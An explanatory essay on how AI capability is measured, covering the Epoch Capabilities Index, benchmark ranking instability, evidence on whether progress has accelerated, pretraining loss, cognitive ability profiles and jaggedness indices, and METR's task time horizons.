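If three models score 140, 150 and 160, we can be fairly sure that the third is the best and the first the worst, but much less sure that the two gaps in capability are equal. Epoch AI says that in theory they are, because the scale is linear and a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

But that even spacing comes from the formula, which assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Under that assumption, going from 50% to 73% on a test always takes as much added capability as going from 73% to 88%. Someone could stretch the top half of the capability scale and bend the curves to match, which might turn the 10-point gap at the top into a 20-point gap. Both versions would predict exactly the same scores, so benchmark results cannot show which spacing is right.

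Examiners have used this curve for decades and it fits many benchmarks tolerably well, so the choice isn't arbitrary. Epoch AI also makes only limited claims about the spacing between scores. It calls single values meaningless in isolation and warns that other things people care about may not be linear on its scale. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a system can finish half the time. The same few years of progress therefore look linear on the index but exponential when measured by time horizon. The objection has little effect on rankings, but it should make people wary of claims that AI "improved twice as much".

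### When tests disagree about the order

Combining rankings is also a problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions: if every voter prefers one candidate to another, that candidate should rank higher in the result; no single voter should dictate the outcome; and the order of two candidates should depend only on how voters rank those two.

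Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat AI tests as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a coding test ranks three models A, B, C, a memory test ranks them B, C, A, and a law test ranks them C, A, B. A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no overall ranking agrees with all three majorities.

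Arrow's theorem covers methods that use only rankings. It does not apply directly to an average or the ECI, which also use the size of each lead, but these methods assume that leads on different tests are comparable. Zhang and Hardt also examined seven existing benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the order of the models differed between tests within a benchmark, the more the benchmark's overall ranking changed after trivial alterations. Broad benchmarks, the kind one would want for general-purpose AI, therefore tend to give less stable rankings.

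A model's ECI score can shift when results for other models come in, even if nobody has tested that model again, because Epoch AI fits all the data together. In practice the shifts are small, and tests mostly agree when one model is a generation ahead of another. The shifts matter more at the top of the table, where a point or two separates the leaders and companies publicize the difference.

Companies can also train their models for the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the gap between open and closed models may be wider than it appears in the index. Developers may also report only their flattering results. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results, but this does not correct scores inflated by training for the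 test.

### Whether progress has sped up

Measuring the speed of AI progress requires knowing how far apart models are, as well as which is better, and those distances are the least secure part of an index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, nonetheless lists detecting sudden accelerations among the method's uses. A claim that a trend has changed slope is easier to defend than a claim about its exact slope. If a line has been straight for years and then turns upwards, either progress has sped up or something about the measurement has changed at that moment.

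Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such bends in the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to the early data up to a cut-off. They then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, moved the cut-off forward by one data point, and repeated the test.

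A single straight line fitted poorly on three of the four measures. Two separate lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the analysis does not establish a precise rate.

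WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration with confidence. The three measures that did show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have trained models most intensively. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three independent measures would be.

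### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR looked for a more recent acceleration at one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. They saw internal test scores, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

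METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the later data included three internal models stronger than any the public had seen. According to the findings Mowshowitz quotes, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

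METR's overall judgement was also a doubling on clearly specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were added. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

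Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's cautions. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

Inputs could also explain a bend in the trend, but only if they began growing faster, because steady growth would go with a steady trend. Anthropic uses far more computing power than it did, but that power was already growing quickly before October 2025, and METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up. According to Rodriguez, METR concluded that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

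That 80% figure is the hardest number in the report to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The remaining public evidence includes informal polls in which employees estimated their own speed-up at as much as twelvefold. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

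Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. That may well be true, but readers still have to take METR's word on the cause. This matters because a two-year advance in one year is also the threshold at which Anthropic's safety policy calls for further precautions.

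The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. When the ECI trend is separated by company, the 2024 acceleration is almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models don't start improving faster until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. On this reading, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI did, and coding agents may have played a smaller part than METR supposes.

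METR's report is partly compatible with this, since it says that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. A late gain from reasoning should produce one bend in the trend line and then a straight line, whereas AI that helps to build better AI could keep steepening it. One year of scores is too short to tell these explanations apart, and Anthropic withheld the internal evidence that might settle the question.

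### Pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published a different kind of single number, pretraining loss, which does not involve benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, across the tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would give zero.

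*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI, reports the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing important new mathematics in 2026. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the first figure is equivalent to guessing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at each step, and the last to guessing among 2.1. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in the post that loss will stay informative after today's benchmarks stop being useful, and that new abilities tend to appear as it falls.

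The sevenfold acceleration that METR found comes from these figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

OpenAI attributes most of the faster fall to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests a similar explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, much of the acceleration came from OpenAI catching up, and it supports Patel's forecast less than it first appears to.

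The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even when the model has improved. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but the sample of code is small.

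A larger problem is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, including how to reason. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the company's own loss curve and compares loss with AECI. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives some of the figures for OpenAI's models.

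| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Tracking only loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their index scores differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet it ranks third of the four on the index, 12 points behind o3. The three Claude Sonnet models from 3.5 to 3.7 had almost the same loss, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so most of the progress in that period came from later stages of training.

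In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026 and 166 by mid-September. It rose by a little over a point a month in both periods, even though the loss curve turned sharply downwards near the start of the second. Three scores, two of them uncertain by a few points, are not enough to rule out a modest acceleration, but they show nothing close to a sevenfold one.

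## How can an uneven profile of abilities be measured?

A user cannot learn from a composite index, or from pretraining loss, whether a model can read a diagram or remember last week's instructions. An ability profile is more useful here because it keeps a separate score for each kind of ability. A profile doesn't require weights, but its designers still have to decide what counts as an ability, how to test for it and what to compare the scores with.

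### Tasks and abilities

Most AI tests measure performance at a task. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) argued that such tests suit specialised systems, such as chess programs, but not systems that people will use for jobs the designers didn't foresee. For those, testers need to measure abilities. The paper defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to do well across a range of information-processing tasks.

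An ability is a construct that researchers can't observe directly, so they infer it from results on several tasks. Each task is a measuring instrument, like a thermometer. An ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient. Driving takes spatial ability, but someone with excellent spatial ability may still fail a driving test because of poor eyesight.

AI systems can also fail a reasoning test for reasons other than weak reasoning. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test on which the models of the time did worse than most people. When testers described the same puzzles in text, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also found that enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles, without changing their logic, made models much worse at them. A tester who treated either set of low scores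 as evidence of weak reasoning would probably have been measuring weak perception. The tests would then have lacked construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

### Which abilities to list

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of dividing a model's abilities into categories. One borrows categories such as memory and reasoning from the study of human cognition. The leading theories have about ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to fit on a chart. But a list made for human minds may leave out skills that only machines have, and researchers have not yet shown that models with high scores on cognitive tests also do practical work well.

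A profile of practical skills, such as coding and writing, is easier for a customer to interpret, and many benchmarks for such skills already exist. But it is hard to decide how many skills to include. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, lists 232 work activities, and its European counterpart, ESCO, lists about 14,000 skills. Any shorter list is somewhat arbitrary and may need to change as AI changes the work.

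The remaining option is to build the profile from the tasks people use AI for and the economic value of those tasks. Policymakers may care about this most. However, this evidence is available only after a system is in use, which is late for anyone who wants a warning.

The choice between profiling practical skills and profiling cognitive abilities affects which weaknesses are visible. GPT-6 Astra's very low score on the Legal Agent Benchmark would stand out in a profile of practical skills. A cognitive profile has no entry for law, so the same failure would appear, if at all, as a weakness in an ability such as planning or memory.

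Even when abilities are divided more finely, each score is still an average over questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can answer one prompt correctly and a very similar one wrongly, sometimes because of a small change in wording or format. A user who knows that a model scores 80% in mathematics may therefore not be able to tell which questions it will get wrong.

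### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues also propose a way to measure how uneven a profile is. They first compare the model with people on each test:

z = (model's score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. A z-score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above that average, which puts it ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. The researchers clip the z-scores at a limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that a few vastly superhuman results don't outweigh the rest. The clipped scores make up the jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is the jaggedness index. The index is zero if a model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount at everything.

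Morris and colleagues give an example using two of Google's Gemini models. Their mathematics test is the 2025 AIME, an American competition with 15 questions, on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99. For visual reasoning they use ARC-AGI-1, on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, so its z-score is −1.02. The two z-scores average 0.49 and each lies about 1.50 from that average, so the index is 1.50.

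Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests, but its largest gain was in visual reasoning, and its index fell to 0.91. The last two rows of the table are invented cases, calculated with the same human figures.

| System | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, if its mathematics fell to the human average | 0 | −1.02 | −0.51 | 0.51 |
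| A system with full marks on both tests | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

The imagined system in the third row has a lower index than Gemini 3 Pro, although it is simply a worse version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The index can fall because a weakness has improved or because a strength has been lost, and only the full profile shows which of these happened.

The system in the last row makes no mistakes, but its index is not zero because full marks on the AIME are more standard deviations above the human average than full marks on ARC-AGI-1. No system can reach the limit of 3 on either test. On tests where systems can exceed that limit, clipping can hide unevenness. A system that scored 4 standard deviations above the human average on one task and 40 above it on another would get 3 for both, so its profile would look perfectly even.

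The two tests also use different human comparison groups. AIME contestants are strong young mathematicians, whom the paper counts as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 human scores come from a more general group. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME. Compared with them, both Gemini models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and the indices would rise to about 2.0 and 1.3. The newer model would still look smoother, but both would look considerably more jagged than they do in the paper.

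The calculation also uses only two tests, which makes the index just half the gap between their scores, and a different pair could reverse the trend. Morris and colleagues offer the calculation to illustrate the method and do not endorse the benchmarks, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that Gemini models, let alone AI in general, are becoming less jagged.

The index is more informative alongside the capability floor, the level a system reaches in its weakest relevant abilities. In the example, the floor rose from −1.02 to 0.47, which is clearer evidence of improvement than the fall in the index. Morris and colleagues treat the floor as the measure of how general a system is. They also suggest that a higher floor may make a system more dangerous, since attacking a computer network, for instance, takes planning and background knowledge as well as coding. A very jagged system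 may need people to cover for its weaknesses and so be less able to act alone. Morris and colleagues call for research to test these hypotheses.

### Ten domains and one score

The best-known cognitive profile of AI comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI with the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarizes more than a century of research on human ability tests and has shaped most modern IQ tests. The paper divides intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each.

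| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (AGI score)** | **27%** | **57%** |

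Both columns now describe older models, and the project's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues present the scores, lists no newer ones. The table is still a good example of what a total score hides. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from either kind of long-term memory, storage or retrieval. Storage means learning something new and keeping it, such as the main conflict in a film the user showed the model last weekend. Retrieval includes recalling facts without inventing them, and both models often invented them.

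*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that nobody can declare success on a favourable subset. It also points out that the definition does not state whether a system need only perform when prompted or must also use its abilities unprompted.

Grading is another weak point, because two careful graders could give the same model different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task and give examples, but they leave people to judge whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions does make it harder for developers to train a model for the test.

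Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on their total score. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for memory storage would score 90% but have a kind of amnesia. They also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model with a large working memory can appear to remember earlier conversations by rereading a long record of them. This takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail for work that builds up over weeks. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile.

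Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott use the profile to judge how close AGI is by looking at the domains where models still lose points. In October 2025 they expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, including those in vision and hearing, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. That forecast depends on how hard the missing 43 points are to get, which the total of 57% does not measure. Fable 5.2's trouble with memory in Vending-Bench suggests that the gap in memory storage was still open in November 2026, though that simulation does not test storage directly.

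### Attempts to repair the average

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes weighting each domain by its centrality, meaning how much the other abilities depend on it. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn, whereas a system that retains nothing lacks something essential to intelligence, so the two failures should not lower a score equally. Nobody has measured centrality for AI, so the proposed weights rest mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people.

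The illustrative weights do not have the effect the argument requires. Reasoning gets 14% and general knowledge 13%, but memory storage gets only 7%, less than under equal weighting. Applied to the table above, the weights would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%, even though the model has no long-term storage. This is probably because the correlations come from people, almost all of whom can form new memories. Such data cannot show how much a mind loses when that ability is missing. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point and would revise them after experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others.

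A different approach is to penalise imbalance whichever domain is weak. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages with one adjustable number, p:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here each s is a domain score and n is the number of domains. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls further the weakest domains dominate more and more. Fourati takes the mean of the results as p runs from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.)

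The geometric mean exposes the missing memory, but the size of the penalty is partly arbitrary. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If the constant were one hundredth, the same model's geometric mean would be about 39%. Small improvements from zero also have large effects. Fourati considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on memory storage. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

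Fourati argues that the stricter score is more realistic because it gives GPT-5 24%, close to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But percentages on unrelated scales can easily match by chance. GPT-6.2 now gets nearly full marks on those puzzles, and that does not prove its abilities are almost perfectly balanced.

Which average to use depends on the purpose. A strict average is appropriate when a job needs all ten abilities at once, because the weakest one limits the result. If a person can take over the part the model does badly, the ordinary average may be more accurate.

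Reynolds raises a separate problem that no average can fix, which is that testers usually measure a profile only once. Three further measurements would show whether the abilities last:

- **Profile stability.** Testers repeat the whole set of tests after a delay, with rephrased questions or with some tools removed, and check whether the strengths and weaknesses keep their pattern.
- **Durable learning.** They teach the system new facts and procedures, then test it after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without notes.
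- **Error decay.** They give the system several attempts at a hard task, with feedback, and measure how far its errors fall.

If every score halved, the pattern would stay the same and the old and new profiles would still correlate perfectly, so Reynolds would also report the change in overall level. The durable-learning test is the most useful of the three for models like GPT-5 because it would distinguish a system that has learned something from one that is rereading its notes.

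### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a plan that addresses several of these problems, especially the mismatched human comparisons. It lists ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once.

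The list differs from the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* in ways that would change a system's score. It drops mathematics and reading as separate entries and adds attention and metacognition. Speed was worth 10 points in the earlier scheme, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off the list and recommend measuring it for every faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

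One protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty and remain private so that no model can have trained on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and access to tools. The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

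Using the same human sample for every test prevents anyone from making a model look more or less jagged by comparing it with competition mathematicians on one test and ordinary adults on another. But a system cannot beat more than 100% of the sample, so this percentile profile would also stop showing progress far above human level.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real-world settings. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would meet this standard. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but most people would surely still fall short. A system could therefore fail to meet the standard and still have a more even profile than many people in the sample.

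Researchers also disagree about what to test. Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest and users will never use the model alone. Reynolds would remove or degrade the tools to see which abilities remain. Both results are useful. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses measure different things, and a profile that reported only one of them would mislead some readers.

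The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems. Several faculties lacked good private tests, so Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest produced new tests, and zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes the work behind a winning entry on executive functions. The plan also requires a human sample to calculate percentiles, and this is likely to be the expensive part.

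### Matching profiles to jobs

A profile would be most useful if it could predict how a system will perform on tasks it hasn't been tested on. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare this to the high jump in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres predicts the next jump better than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts, because the percentage means little without the height of the bar.

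Benchmarks seldom record how demanding their questions are. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a way to add this information, by rating every question for how much it demands of each ability. Prunty and colleagues wrote scales from 0 to 5 for 18 abilities and had two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate questions from existing benchmarks. They dropped two abilities on which the raters did not agree. Hard questions tended to demand many abilities together, so they merged the remaining 16 into eight broader ones. They were left with 19,535 usable questions.

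They then estimated the abilities of six AI systems from which questions each system got right. Their statistical model resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it estimates eight abilities instead of one and gives a shortfall in one ability more weight than a surplus in another.

The other half of the comparison comes from a survey of employees in six broad areas of work, with 410 responses kept after quality checks. Each employee picked the five most important of 18 work activities, such as analysing data or building rapport. For each activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of the system's ability scores, weighted by those points.

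Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. The six systems' profiles were similar, with high estimates for factual memory, language and social understanding and low ones for planning actions and tracking objects. The best systems were ahead mainly in planning and in combining information. Employees also wanted similar things from their robot helpers across activities. The ranking hardly depended on how far strengths could offset weaknesses, since Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for at least 17 of the 18 activities under every setting the researchers tried.

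A single number can rank AI systems as well as a profile can if the same systems do best on every test, but users still need the profile to know what not to trust them with. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one general factor explained 92% of the variation in four benchmark scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. In people, such a factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variation in test results. AI models therefore seem to differ from one another along a single dimension more than people do. Researchers can still call these models jagged, because jaggedness describes how a model's abilities compare with people's. If every model had the same odd strengths and weaknesses, all of them would be jagged and one number could still rank them perfectly.

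Models may also be growing less alike. Krakauer's figure fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but that calculation covers only four models and could easily be due to chance. Prunty and colleagues mixed old and small systems, such as GPT-4o mini, with much stronger ones, so profiles might matter more when choosing between the best models released in the same month.

The shape of the workplace profiles is uncertain. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that level 4 on the scale for one ability may not be as demanding as level 4 on another. A higher estimate for language than for planning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that language is the stronger ability. The scales also lack human test results, so nobody can yet calculate a jaggedness index from them.

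The method has not passed a test on actual work. The researchers checked it on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they knew, and the estimated profiles closely matched the shape of the true ones, with a correlation of 0.92. But the simulated systems followed the method's assumptions, which real systems may not. The suitability scores also only compare systems with one another. Employees judged how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required, so the method could rank six systems for a job that none of them could do.

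The questions were mostly text, and the systems answered without the tools and external memory that agents often have at work. The employees also described how people do their jobs, and AI systems may do the same work differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of coding, where human programmers rely heavily on planning, while AI systems often succeed by matching patterns. A system that plans poorly could therefore look unsuitable for coding even if it writes good code.

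## What does the length of task an AI can finish tell us?

Unlike the workplace suitability scores, METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, compares AI systems directly with people. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's graph of rising time horizons is famous well beyond the field. Even Nathan Witkin, in his hostile Transformer essay *Against the METR graph*, notes that the graph is how many people first meet the argument that AI will matter a great deal.

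### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to speed up software for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

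To find out how long each task takes, METR hired skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average and took the geometric mean of their successful times. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no successful times.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline:

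chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a task's difficulty comes from how long it takes people rather than from other AI systems' scores.

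For example, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure, 289 minutes, is h. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β × ln(289 ÷ 27) must equal ln 4, which makes β about 0.58. This means that halving the length of a task multiplies the model's odds of success by about 1.5.

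### Why the curve says little about high reliability

The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 95% horizon of about 2 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, but neither figure is very reliable.

One reason is that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. Thomas Kwa explains in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that improving only on very long tasks flattens a model's curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even though the model has become no worse at anything. The Decoder noticed that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as older models', and concluded that Opus 4.5 is mainly better at longer tasks. That may be right, but the shape of the curve could have produced some of the pattern.

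The assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length also fails between about 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. The extrapolation from 27 minutes down to 2 covers almost exactly this range, so shortening a task that much should make it only slightly easier for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

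Other assumptions give quite different answers. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) considers a model in which an agent runs the same risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task, so its chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. Starting from the same 289 minutes, this gives a 95% horizon of 21 minutes. The model fits Opus 4.5 poorly, since it gives an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, compared with METR's 27 minutes, but it shows how much depends on the choice of curve.

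Even METR's own curve gives unstable results at 95% reliability. Claude Mythos Preview, released about five months after Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. Those figures imply a 95% horizon of 50 minutes, 25 times that of Opus 4.5, although the 50% horizon had little more than tripled. Such a large gain in highly reliable work would be remarkable, and it is more likely that nobody knew the slope of the curve very well for either model.

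Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### What a horizon of several hours means

A five-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one 1,000-hour task, because many people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

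A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore have solved only about two-thirds of these tasks. Task length predicts the average success rate well enough, but a user can't tell from it which group a particular two-hour job belongs to.

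### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR has changed its set of tasks twice since March 2025, so the later figures in this table are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

| METR's report | System | 50% horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-2 (released 2019) | 2 seconds | Original 170 |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | Original 170 |
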